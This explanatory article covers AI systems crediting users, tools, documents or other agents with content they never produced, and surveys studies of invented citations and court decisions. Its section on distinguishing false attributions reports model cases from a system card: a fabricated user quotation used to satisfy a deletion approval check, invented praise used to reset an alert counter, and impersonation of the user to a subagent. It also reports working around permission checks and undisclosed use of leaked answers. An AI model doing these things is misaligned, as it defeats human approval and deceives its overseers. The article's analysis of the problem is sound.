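# Fabricated attribution: when AI systems credit others with things they never said

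## What is a fabricated attribution?

A fabricated attribution occurs when an AI system credits a named party with content that the party never produced. The party may be the person using the system, a program the system ran, a document or its author, or another AI system. For example, an assistant might claim that a court ruling contains a sentence the judge never wrote, or a coding assistant might report that a test passed when the test program returned nothing.

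People and programs sometimes act on fabricated attributions. The AI company Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a case from internal use. A check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. The model satisfied the check with a made-up quotation from the user that began "Bypass limit for deletes please".

In a more ordinary case, a user asks an AI travel assistant to book a flight from Boston to Lisbon for under 500 dollars. The assistant queries a fare-search program, which times out. It then starts a second AI system to look for offers on the web, which reports a rumour of a sale. Now the assistant has to tell the user what happened.

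### The text a model works from

A chat window shows separate messages from separate speakers, but the language model behind it receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains how software converts a list of messages into that sequence. The software inserts markers to show where the user's and the model's messages begin. The model then continues the sequence with likely text, whether or not that text has a source. Hugging Face warns that if the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, and so produce words the user never wrote.

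The application, not the model, labels each stretch of text with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, defines a role as the source of a message and lists five. They are "system" for messages from OpenAI, "developer" for messages from whoever built the application, "user" for messages from the end user, "assistant" for the model's own output, and "tool" for the output of a program.

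Roles are only a rough guide to who produced what. OpenAI also describes the user role as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Developers can send messages in the assistant role that the model never wrote, and the reference for OpenAI's programming interface describes such messages only as "presumed to have been generated by the model". Anthropic's interface has no tool role. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a program's output goes in a user message, in a block of its own type. If the travel assistant ran on Claude, the fare program's timeout would reach the model in a "user" message, though the user didn't write it.

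The software that assembles this text, runs programs for the model and returns the results is the harness. Developers also call it a scaffold, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how much confusion surrounds the two words. A program that the model can ask for is a tool. Anthropic's documentation gives the steps for a tool that a developer supplies:

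1. The model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and a set of arguments (here the two cities and the date).
2. The application extracts the arguments and performs the operation.
3. The application sends the output back to the model as a tool result.

The model receives only a description of the tool and whatever text comes back, not the code that runs in between. After a timeout, that text might be only "request timed out", which developers can flag as an error, as Anthropic explains. Because that text contains no fare, any fare the assistant attributes to the search did not come from it.

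The harness also limits what a model can have read. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied conversations from 2023 and 2024 with an assistant that could neither browse the web nor run code. Some users gave it a web address and told it to fetch data from there. When users asked for something that required an ability the assistant lacked, its replies ranged from plain refusals to what the study calls "fabricated compliance". The sentence "the page lists three fares" could be an honest report from a product that can browse the web but not from one that can't, even if both use the same model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore make a useful distinction between the "assistant", which is the whole deployed system, and the "model", which is the language model that generates its replies.

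An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, and a subagent is an agent that another agent starts and instructs. Anthropic has described a software-writing system with three agents, one to plan, one to generate the code and one to evaluate it. Subagents tend to read a lot and return a short summary, usually 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, a site for practitioners. So the travel agent never sees the web forum where its subagent found the rumour, only its subagent's note about the forum.

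Earlier material can also drop out of the stream. ChatGPT truncates conversations that grow too long for the model, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model can still access. Daily Dose of Data Science describes how agent harnesses summarise older history or hide old tool outputs. By the end of a long job, an agent may be relying on a summary when it reports what the user first wrote.

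### The four parts of an attribution

An attribution names a party, gives some content, refers to an occasion, and presents the wording as either verbatim or paraphrase. Suppose an AI tells a user, "You told me this morning that 550 dollars would be fine." The party is the user, the content is permission to spend 550 dollars, and the occasion is this morning's conversation. The lack of quotation marks around the user's words makes this a paraphrase, so only the meaning has to match what the user said. The attribution is a fabrication if the record of that conversation contains nothing from the user with that meaning.

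The party is whoever produced the content, regardless of the role under which it reached the model. What counts as producing content varies slightly by kind of party. Users say or approve things, tools return results, authors write documents, and agents send messages.

Reports of what someone said often leave the occasion implicit, which makes it easy to overlook. Suppose the user had approved a 550-dollar fare in January for a different trip. Using "You approved 550 dollars" as permission for the Lisbon flight would misreport what the user really said, because that approval was for the other trip.

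A paraphrase has to keep the meaning of the original, and a quotation also has to keep its exact words. If the user wrote "under 500 dollars", an agent can accurately report that the user wanted to pay less than 500 dollars. "About 500 dollars" is wrong even as a paraphrase, because it allows a fare of 520. There is probably no general rule for how large a difference has to be to matter, since that depends on what someone will do with the report. Writing "about" does no harm in a summary of the week's requests, but it may cost the user money in an instruction to pay.

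Researchers also use "attribution" in other senses, two of which could be confused with this one. In work on citations, it usually means the link between a claim and a source that supports it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that this work mostly takes the source as given. The second sense appears in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), which examines whether a model can correctly state which parts of its input influenced its answer. A "false attribution" in this sense is an error about influence. The travel agent would make one if it listed the forum post among the things it relied on when the post had made no difference to its answer, even if it quoted the post perfectly.

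Two existing categories overlap with fabricated attribution without matching it. Anthropic measures "input hallucination", which it defines as "Hallucinating or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs, or past user turns". That covers most errors about material in a single agent's input, but not errors about a book or court ruling that the model cites from its training. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies misleading output and has a category for claims about information sources. This category includes fabricated citations, invented quotes and real citations used out of context. It also includes a model's failure to disclose that it generated some content itself, but that omission isn't fabricated attribution because it credits nobody with anything.

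### Invented, transferred, distorted

Fabricated attributions take three forms. In an invented attribution, nobody produced the credited content. In a transferred attribution, someone other than the named party produced it. In a distorted attribution, the named party did produce something, but the AI system's account of it is materially different.

Anthropic reports a plain case of invention. Fable 5.1 was supposed to count consecutive alerts that no human had responded to. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter.

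Transfers need at least two possible sources, so they are a risk wherever several people share one assistant. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on such settings, includes the case of a robot that talks with several people in turn. When the speaker changes, the system can credit one person's profile or history to another, so that real preferences are attributed to the wrong person.

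*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) provides examples of the distorted form. It examined how language models answer questions about the kinds of documents journalists use, and found that they turned tentative statements into definite ones. The models also took concerns that a news article had quoted from a source and restated them as plain fact. Dropping the speaker's name loses an attribution without creating a false one. But if the model goes on to write "the article states that ...", it has credited the article with its source's opinion, which is a transfer.

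One message can contain several forms of fabricated attribution. In another session that Anthropic describes, a subagent refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with a message that opened "I am [human user name]", and in it claimed that the user had written the review and its six inline comments. The user had written neither, and had typed only "post". Fable 5.1 had also expanded that one-word order into a detailed one, which included an instruction not to ask for confirmation again. An automatic permission check blocked the command.

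### Reporting on the Lisbon flight

Suppose the subagent writes to the travel agent: "One forum post mentions a rumour of a sale next week. I found nothing about it from the airline." The travel agent could then truthfully report this to the user as follows.

> I haven't booked anything yet. You asked for a fare under 500 dollars, but the fare search timed out, so I have no prices. A subagent found one forum post that mentions a rumour of a sale next week, but found nothing from the airline.

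This short report correctly credits all four kinds of party. It is also a relay, because the agent passes on what another party is supposed to have said. The report preserves the rumour's provenance, meaning the history of the claim, by showing that an anonymous traveller posted it and the subagent read it before the agent repeated it.

Each of the following sentences would make the report false in a different place.

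| Party credited | False report | Form | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | "You told me that 550 dollars would be fine." | Invented: the user never discussed a higher price | The log of the user's messages |
| Tool | "The fare search returned a seat at 462 dollars." | Invented: the search returned only a timeout | The tool log |
| Document | "The airline's website announces a sale next week." | Transferred: the claim came from a forum post | The airline's page, and the subagent's own transcript |
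| Other agent | "The subagent confirmed a sale next week." | Distorted: the subagent reported a rumour | The message that the subagent sent back |

It is not always clear whether a statement is invented or distorted. The 550 dollars in the table seems invented, because the sentence presents it as a separate concession and the user made none, but it could also be seen as a distortion of the 500 that the user did mention.

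A harness can keep nearly all of these records. According to Wang and colleagues, a trace of an agent's run may include instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls, tool outputs and messages between agents. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the complete record of a run a transcript, and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. In its example, an agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. The agent's statement credits no one, whereas "The booking system returned a confirmation number" credits the booking system and can be checked against the tool log.

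A checker can expose the subagent's supposed confirmation by comparing it with the subagent's original message. The user's supposed concession is harder to expose because it has no original, so the checker needs a complete log to establish that the user never said it. If the log begins halfway through the conversation, or a summary replaces the early messages, the checker cannot rule out that the user said it earlier. Claims about web pages can also be hard to check because the airline may change its site between the report and the check. A copy saved at the time of the search would avoid this problem.

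According to OpenAI, users typically see their own messages and the assistant's replies, but only sometimes the assistant's exchanges with tools. The traveller can reject the story about the 550 dollars from memory and can check the airline's website. But the records that would show that the 462-dollar fare and the subagent's confirmation were fabricated may never appear on the traveller's screen.

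## How does it differ from any other false statement?

Suppose the airline really was selling a seat to Lisbon for 462 dollars when the fare search timed out. The travel agent's sentence "The fare search returned a seat at 462 dollars" would still be false, because the search returned no fares. The traveller could buy the seat at that price and never notice the error.

Cases like this are the starting point of an argument for treating fabricated attribution as a category of its own. The argument has three premises:

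1. Whether a party said something and whether it is true are separate questions, so an attribution can be false even when its content is true.
2. A false attribution can do harm that the same content would not do without it.
3. Errors that differ in these ways are worth counting, checking for and correcting separately.

The first premise is easy to establish. The second takes more work, and a critic can grant both and still reject the third.

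The argument would also hold if a person made the false statement. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that AI hallucinations are a distinct form of misinformation because they arise without beliefs or any intent to deceive. That may distinguish an AI system's errors from a human's, but it doesn't distinguish an invented quotation from an invented fare, because it applies equally to both.

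### True claims with false attributions

One of the false reports about the Lisbon flight was "The airline's website announces a sale next week." Whether the website announces a sale is a separate question from whether there will be one.

| | The website announces a sale | The website announces nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **There will be a sale** | True claim, true attribution | True claim, fabricated attribution: the agent took the sale from a forum post, and the post was right |
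| **There will be no sale** | False claim, true attribution: the airline published the notice by mistake | False claim, fabricated attribution |

Someone who checks only whether a sale takes place will accept both cases in the top row and reject both in the bottom row. They will miss the fabricated attribution at the top right and fault the agent at the bottom left, which reported the website correctly. To test the attribution, they have to look at the website.

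"Who said it" is often less simple than the columns suggest. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Goffman (1981) divides the ordinary idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator voices the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words state and who is committed to them. In everyday talk one person usually fills all three roles, but a clerk who reads a deposition aloud is only its animator. When an interpreter translates a politician's speech, the interpreter is the animator, a speechwriter may be the author, and the politician is still the principal.

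*Interactive Footing* (2007) applies this scheme to a story in which a woman, Ann, repeats something her husband Don said. Ann is the animator, but she holds Don accountable as the author. An AI system that reports a user's words is in Ann's position. If the attribution is invented, the system has composed the words itself and named the user as their author and principal.

Goffman's roles also help explain why quotation and paraphrase have different standards. A quotation presents the party as the author of those exact words. In a paraphrase, the model chooses the wording, but the position must still belong to the party. Even an exact quotation may misrepresent the party's position. Shao describes how Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as though it were factual. Because the article's writer was joking, they were the author of the claim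 but not its principal, and a system that reports it as their honest view misattributes the position.

### Borrowed authority

A claim with a source attached looks better supported than the same claim alone. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with 303 people in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own through a website and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw answers with no citations, while others saw answers with one or five numbered links. For some of those with links, the researchers replaced the relevant pages with random ones from earlier participants' questions.

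The random links come close to testing false attribution alone, because ChatGPT produced the answers in the same way for everyone and only the supposed sources changed. People trusted answers with random links more than answers with no links, but less than answers with relevant links. Five links did not increase trust any more than one did.

Participants checked links in only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.77 percent, although 83 of the 197 participants who saw links checked at least one. Ding and colleagues counted a link as checked even if the participant only held the mouse over its number to see the address. When participants checked random links, they gave the answers an average rating of 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Checking seems to remove the extra trust, but participants chose which links to inspect,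 so some of them may have checked because they already distrusted the answer.

This experiment doesn't establish the further claim that attributions discourage checking, because answers without citations had no links to inspect and so provided no baseline. The experiment tested numbered links, and it is unclear how far the result applies to a sentence such as "the airline confirmed this", which names a party and reports what it said.

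A false statement can borrow authority without citing anyone. "Fares rose 11.3 percent" sounds more reliable than "fares rose", even if someone made up the number. But a false attribution borrows its authority from a particular person, who may object.

### Harm to the party credited

An invented quotation can mislead the reader, as an invented fare misleads a traveller, but it can also harm the person whose name is on it. The U.S. Supreme Court considered that harm in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson was a psychoanalyst who had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives. The journalist Janet Malcolm interviewed him and published a long article that put many passages in quotation marks. Masson sued for libel (written defamation). None of the six passages before the Supreme Court appeared word for word in more than 40 hours of tapes, but Malcolm said she had taken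 notes of other, untaped conversations.

According to the Court, a fabricated quotation can injure a reputation in two ways. It can attribute an untrue factual statement to the speaker, such as a false confession to a crime. It can also suggest a bad trait or an attitude that the speaker doesn't hold, whether or not the quoted statement is true. The Court's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a magazine had made that up, it could have harmed Lennon however popular the Beatles were. Likewise, a report of Masson boasting that he was the greatest analyst who ever lived might damage him whether or not he was. This is the top right of the table, where a true claim is falsely attributed.

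As a public figure, Masson had to show that Malcolm had published a falsehood knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The U.S. Supreme Court held that deliberately changing someone's words meets this standard only if the change materially alters their meaning. The article had Masson say that he took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better", while on tape he said he "just liked it", a difference the Court found immaterial. The article also quoted him as saying that he was "like an intellectual gigolo" to two senior colleagues. On tape he had said that he was "much too junior" for important analysts "to be caught dead with". The Court decided that a jury could find a material difference there and in four other passages.

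A lower court had protected altered quotations as long as they were a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. The Supreme Court rejected this because readers take quotation marks to mean that they are getting the speaker's statement, not the writer's interpretation. The same reasoning would count against an assistant that puts its own guess about a user's wishes in quotation marks, even if the guess is sensible.

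The decision settled only that Masson's case could go to a jury. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in a second trial found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel requires.

Only some fabricated attributions harm the party credited. A fare-search program has no reputation to lose, and an anonymous forum poster has little.

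### Approvals and instructions

An instruction such as "Delete the old files" is neither true nor false. If an agent claims that the user wrote it, the rows of the table do not apply, and the only factual question is whether the user wrote it.

Who is speaking matters more for a permission than for a factual claim. The price of a seat is the same whoever reports it, but permission to spend a traveller's money counts only if it comes from the traveller or someone acting for them. Goffman makes a similar point about commands such as "Shut the window". Listeners hear them as coming from someone in a particular social capacity, "the words taking their authority from this capacity".

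The made-up quotation "Bypass limit for deletes please" worked because the check required the user's approval, and no claim about the files, true or false, could have satisfied it. Anthropic also reports rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized.

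Ordinary false statements can lead to harmful actions too. An agent might delete files because it wrongly believes they are duplicates. If the harness requires approval for deletions, the user has a chance to catch that mistake, unless the agent fabricates the approval. This seems the strongest of the proposed differences, though it applies only to instructions and approvals.

### Is it only a false statement about a speaker?

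A critic can reply that all of this describes ordinary false statements whose subject is a speaker. If an airline neither announced a sale nor flies to Greenland, then "The airline announced a sale" and "The airline flies to Greenland" are false in the same way. False statements about prices or dates also have typical harms and need their own records to check, but nobody proposes a separate theory of falsity for them. A false statement can also damage the airline's reputation without a made-up quotation, as "The airline is bankrupt" would.

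*Masson* gives this objection some support. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected "any special test of falsity for quotations" and applied libel law's usual rule, which overlooks minor inaccuracies. Justice White, who dissented in part, thought the majority too lenient. He thought the issue was whether Masson spoke the words, not whether anything they asserted was true, so a writer who knew Masson hadn't spoken them had knowingly published a falsehood. But White, too, relied on the ordinary kind of falsity and only applied it more strictly.

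The objection refutes any claim that false attributions are false in some special way. It is weaker against the third premise, which is about whether to track them separately. Perjury is also only a false statement, but courts have good reason to treat it separately because they rely on testimony. People and programs likewise rely on attributions when they decide whether to trust a claim or permit an action, and checking only the content can miss a false attribution.

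Some evidence also suggests that one kind of error can increase while the other decreases. Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions it had to answer without looking anything up, partly because it declined to answer less often. But in a separate automated audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 hallucinated its inputs, such as user requests, significantly less than earlier models. A single "hallucination" score would have hidden this difference, though the comparison is only suggestive because it relies on different tests of one family of models.

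### Silent use, sycophancy and forgery

A model can also use a source without crediting it. To measure this, Anthropic gave its models coding tasks whose solutions were already somewhere in the files they could read. The fix might be in an earlier change that had been reversed, for instance, or in a newer release of the same package. Anthropic then checked whether the model's final message told the user where the answer came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1 percent of the time. Three other Claude models had somewhat lower rates, but the sample was small and the differences were not significant. The Mythos 5.1 figure dates from September 2026, and the model's successor followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

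A fabricated attribution names the wrong source, unlike silent use, which repeats someone's words without naming any source. In Goffman's terms, people tend to assume that whoever voices words also composed them, and silent use leaves that assumption uncorrected. The two problems also need different remedies. A model that learned to name a source every time would do very well on Anthropic's test but might still name the wrong one.

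The audit has a separate score for sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as "Unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". Sycophancy doesn't require false attribution, since an assistant can flatter a user about something the user really did say. But the two can occur together. If the traveller wrongly insists, "You told me yesterday that there were seats at 400 dollars," and the assistant apologises for having said so, it credits itself with a statement it never made.

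In a forgery, someone else deceives the model. A scammer might email the travel agent in the traveller's name and approve a 900-dollar fare. If the agent then reports that the traveller approved it, the attribution is false, but the scammer fabricated it, and the agent repeated it after mistakenly trusting the email.

Two other scores in Anthropic's audit relate more closely to this weakness. One measures how readily a model treats claims of permission as verified when it cannot verify them. The other measures how a model behaves after the tester inserts harmful messages into the conversation as if the model had written them. Mythos 5.1 did somewhat worse on both than another recent model, Claude Opus 5, even though it hallucinated its inputs less than earlier models. A model can evidently become more accurate about what its input contains without becoming more careful about who wrote it.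 Comparing the agent's report with its input would not expose the scammer's email, because the two would match, so someone would have to ask the traveller.

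## How often do models cite works that do not exist?

A reference attributes a work to named authors in a fixed format that gives its title, year and place of publication. If the work does not exist, the attribution is invented, and anyone who can search a library catalogue can find that out. This is probably why researchers have measured invented references more thoroughly than other fabricated attributions.

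Reported rates range from a fraction of 1 percent to over 90 percent, mainly because studies measure different things. Some researchers ask a model for references and count how many don't exist. Others search published papers, where invented references are mixed with many more that people found themselves, and where authors and reviewers have already had a chance to remove the invented ones.

### How an invented reference arises

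Training text contains many references in the same few formats, so a language model learns that surnames come before a title and page numbers follow a journal's name. The details of any one paper may appear in that text once or never. When someone asks for sources, the model can always complete the format, and it fills in plausible details where it hasn't learned real ones.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example from marketing. When asked for papers on RFM analysis, a method of ranking customers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. No such article exists, but two of the surnames, the start of the title and the journal name come from real publications.

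To find out when this happens, Niimi used a paper's citation count on Google Scholar to estimate how often its details appear in the training text, since a much-cited paper also turns up in many reference lists, blogs and course notes. GPT-4.1, working without a search tool, suggested five papers on each of twenty computer science topics, and Niimi checked all 100 by hand. Only 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper.

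Niimi then scored how closely the model's record of each real paper matched the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. The score rose by about 0.06 with each doubling of the citation count, and its correlation with the logarithm of that count was 0.75. An S-shaped curve fitted to the rescaled scores reached its midpoint at about 90 citations. The model reproduced records almost word for word for papers with about 1,250 citations or more. These thresholds are rough because they come from one model and 81 papers in one discipline.

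GPT-4.1 also needed more repetition to learn some details than others. It began to get titles and first authors right at fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journal names only at around 1,000 citations. Niimi thinks this is because people mention titles and first authors in ordinary prose, while other details seldom appear outside reference lists. How often the model got the year right had almost no relation to citation count. Niimi suspects that it guesses a year in which the topic was popular.

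Models sometimes fabricate a citation even when the real paper is well known. GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which does not exist. The real article has over 19,000 citations, but Goodfellow's group wrote two papers with nearly the same title, and other people wrote surveys of the subject. The model seems to have merged these works.

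Niimi's prompt may have encouraged the model to invent papers. It required five papers per topic and allowed no explanation, so the model could leave a doubtful field blank but had no natural way to answer with only three papers. Training that rewards guessing over admitting ignorance may have the same effect.

### Real works with wrong details

Most of the errors in Niimi's sample were in references to real papers. A reader can usually still find a paper whose page numbers are wrong. A wrong author list is more serious because it credits the work to someone who didn't write it.

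Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured such errors in models that could search the web. They chose 931 real papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each paper's title and first author and asked for a full record in BibTeX, a common format for bibliographic data. They then compared nine fields in each of the 2,793 records with the published details.

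Only 50.9 percent of the records were correct in every field. Many of the faults in the rest were omissions, and leaving out an issue number does not credit anyone with anything false. Of all the fields that applied, 83.6 percent were correct, 10.1 percent were missing, and 6.3 percent contained something wrong. More than half of the wrong fields were partly right, and only 1.8 percent of all fields had content with no identifiable source. The model took three or more fields from the wrong source, usually a different paper, in just 14 records.

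About 91 percent of records had the right surname for the first author, but the prompt had already supplied it. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname to match, the figure fell to about 80 percent. That drop overstates how often records credited the wrong people, because a third of the records that failed only the stricter test had shortened the list of authors, and about a quarter differed only in how they wrote a name.

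Accuracy again depended on how well known the paper was. The models got 92.7 percent of fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0 percent for little-cited ones and 65.0 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93 percent for the highly cited papers to 41 percent for the recent ones. The models ran a search for more than 97 percent of the recent papers, so the problem was how they used the results. They may have copied details badly from the pages they found or filled them in from memory, but the companies' search interfaces don't show which.

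Every prompt named a real paper, so the experiment can't show how often the same models would invent a work if a user asked for sources on a topic, which is what most studies of invented references test.

### Rates in what models write

In 2023, Walters and Wilder made one of the first careful counts of fabricated references. They used ChatGPT to write short literature reviews on 42 topics with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, and checked the 636 references by hand. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were to works that didn't exist.

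Naser's own audit covers ten later models without search tools. The models produced 69,557 references in four academic fields, and a program looked each one up in three databases. The program scored the best match from 0 to 100, with 60 percent of the weight on the title and 20 percent each on the authors and the year. Naser counted any reference that scored below 80 as hallucinated, which gave rates from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

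Those headline rates include many real works with corrupted details. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found 71 of them. If everything above 65 counts as real, the rates fall to between 9.3 and 23.8 percent, or about 17 percent for all ten models together. Some of the remaining references may also be garbled versions of real titles. Only about 2.5 percent of all references resembled nothing in the databases, but that probably understates the share of invented works, because a made-up title built from common academic words will resemble some real title by chance. The share of wholly invented works in this audit is probably between 2.5 and 17 percent.

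Several of Naser's other results fit Niimi's account of memory. Under the strict rule, the models hallucinated 26.6 percent of references in artificial intelligence, which is well represented online, and 50.1 percent in structural engineering. All ten models did worse when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones. Naser also ran prompts three times. Titles that a model gave in at least two runs matched a real work 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.6 percent for titles it gave in only one. This fits Niimi's account because a model tends to repeat a reference it has learned well, but puts together a new combination each time it invents one.

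Newer models did not always do better. Under the lenient rule, the rate fell from 16.7 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 9.3 percent for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 19.2 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 22.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the ten models were small and cheap, and several of their makers have since released much stronger ones. The rates also apply only to direct requests for references. When Naser asked the same questions without requesting sources, the program found no formal references in 3,030 answers.

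### Rates in published papers

The largest study of invented references in research papers is *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026). They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, posted without peer review on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The rest came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

Zhao and colleagues searched for each title in two large databases. They then used a language model to help remove entries that weren't academic works, and found some of the unmatched titles on Google Scholar. Until late 2022, a small, stable share of titles failed to match because of obscure sources or software errors. The researchers treated any later rise above that share as hallucination. This method estimates how many references are invented but doesn't identify which ones.

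They put the total for 2025 at 146,932, assuming the trend up to August continued to December. The estimate may be too low, because they accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, and so would have missed invented works that had spread from paper to paper. It may also be too high, because they attribute the whole excess to language models. Zhao and colleagues support that attribution by showing that arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44).

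Other researchers have counted individual cases. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three leading language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Their software flagged 4,104 references with no close match in the databases. They then checked each paper's flagged references by hand until they had confirmed a bad one or cleared the paper. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared four supercomputing conferences before and after ChatGPT arrived. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers computing education research, including the SIGCSE technical symposium. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises an audit of biomedical papers that Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*.

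| Audit | What the figure counts | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Share of references, above the level before late 2022 | 0 by definition | August 2025: bioRxiv 0.21%, PubMed Central 0.27%, arXiv 0.39%, SSRN 1.91% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Share of biomedical papers with an invented reference | 2023: 1 in 2,828 | Early 2026: 1 in 277 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Share of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP papers with a bad reference | 2024: 0.28% (20 papers) | 2025: 2.59% (275 papers) |
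| Bienz and colleagues | Share of papers with a non-existent or retitled work | 2021: none | 2025: 3.7% (13 of 353 papers) |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Number of invented references at SIGCSE | 2025: 3 | 2026: 17 |

All five rates rose, but they can't be ranked against each other. A rate for references depends on how many references there are, and a rate for papers depends on how the invented ones are spread among papers. The arXiv papers in the study by Zhao and colleagues have about 30 references each. If 0.39 percent of references were invented and fell at random, the share of papers with at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.0039)³⁰, or about 11 percent. If they all fell in papers whose references were all invented, the share would be 0.39 percent. Zhao and colleagues found that many papers have a few invented references and very few have mostly invented ones.

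The definitions vary too. Sakai and colleagues counted a reference as bad if no such paper existed, or if a similar paper existed but at least two details, such as the title and the authors, were wrong. Their figure therefore includes both invented papers and garbled references to real ones. It is also a minimum, because they looked mainly at references that mentioned arXiv or the conferences themselves.

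Estimates seem to depend heavily on the method. Papers in the *Lancet* audit averaged about 50 references, and one paper in 277 contained invented references, with an average of about 1.4 each. That is roughly one invented reference in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues estimate about one in 370 for PubMed Central, a rate roughly 25 times as high. The audit's count leaves out fabrications that nobody can confirm, while Zhao and colleagues' statistical excess may include real works that had become harder to match for some other reason. The rate still looks uncertain, although its rise over time looks well established.

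Peer review removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3 percent of those references remained in the published versions. Once in print, they can mislead careful people. Sakai and colleagues point out that an author may copy an invented reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model. Bienz and colleagues couldn't prove that AI had produced any of the 38 bad references they found, though AI is the likely source because they found no such references in 2021.

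Invented references also credit real people. Zhao and colleagues found that the names in these references were 22.2 percent less likely than usual to match a real scientist's profile, but the scientists who did match had 68.8 percent more publications than those named in comparable real references. This is consistent with models assembling references from the names most common in their training data.

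### Invented court decisions

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to show a court what the law is, so an invented decision credits a judge with a ruling the judge never made. The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. According to Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers at first stood by the decisions when challenged. They submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

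In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes him as saying that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" He also ordered the lawyers to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion, thereby treating those judges as having a stake in the matter.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since recorded 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 23 November 2026). Each entry is a case in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, though in a few, AI use was only alleged. The total is therefore not a count of invented decisions, since one entry can contain many, as *Mata* does, or none if the problem was a false quotation or a misdescribed ruling. It also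 excludes inventions that no court noticed. Most of the people involved were representing themselves, according to Hicks.

Also, nobody knows how many filings drew on AI, so the total is a poor measure of how often a model invents a case. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many, "all things considered".

The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, but more careful lawyers could also explain it. The recent figures may still rise, because Charlotin adds cases as he learns of them.

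### Has search lowered the rate?

A search tool gives a model a real record to copy, so it should reduce invented citations. None of these studies tested this by giving the same model the same requests with the tool on and off. Rao and Callison-Burch turned search on for every model, while Naser tested models without it and used different requests. In the few cases where GPT-5 chose not to search, nearly all the papers were famous, so its good results there don't show how it would do on papers it doesn't know.

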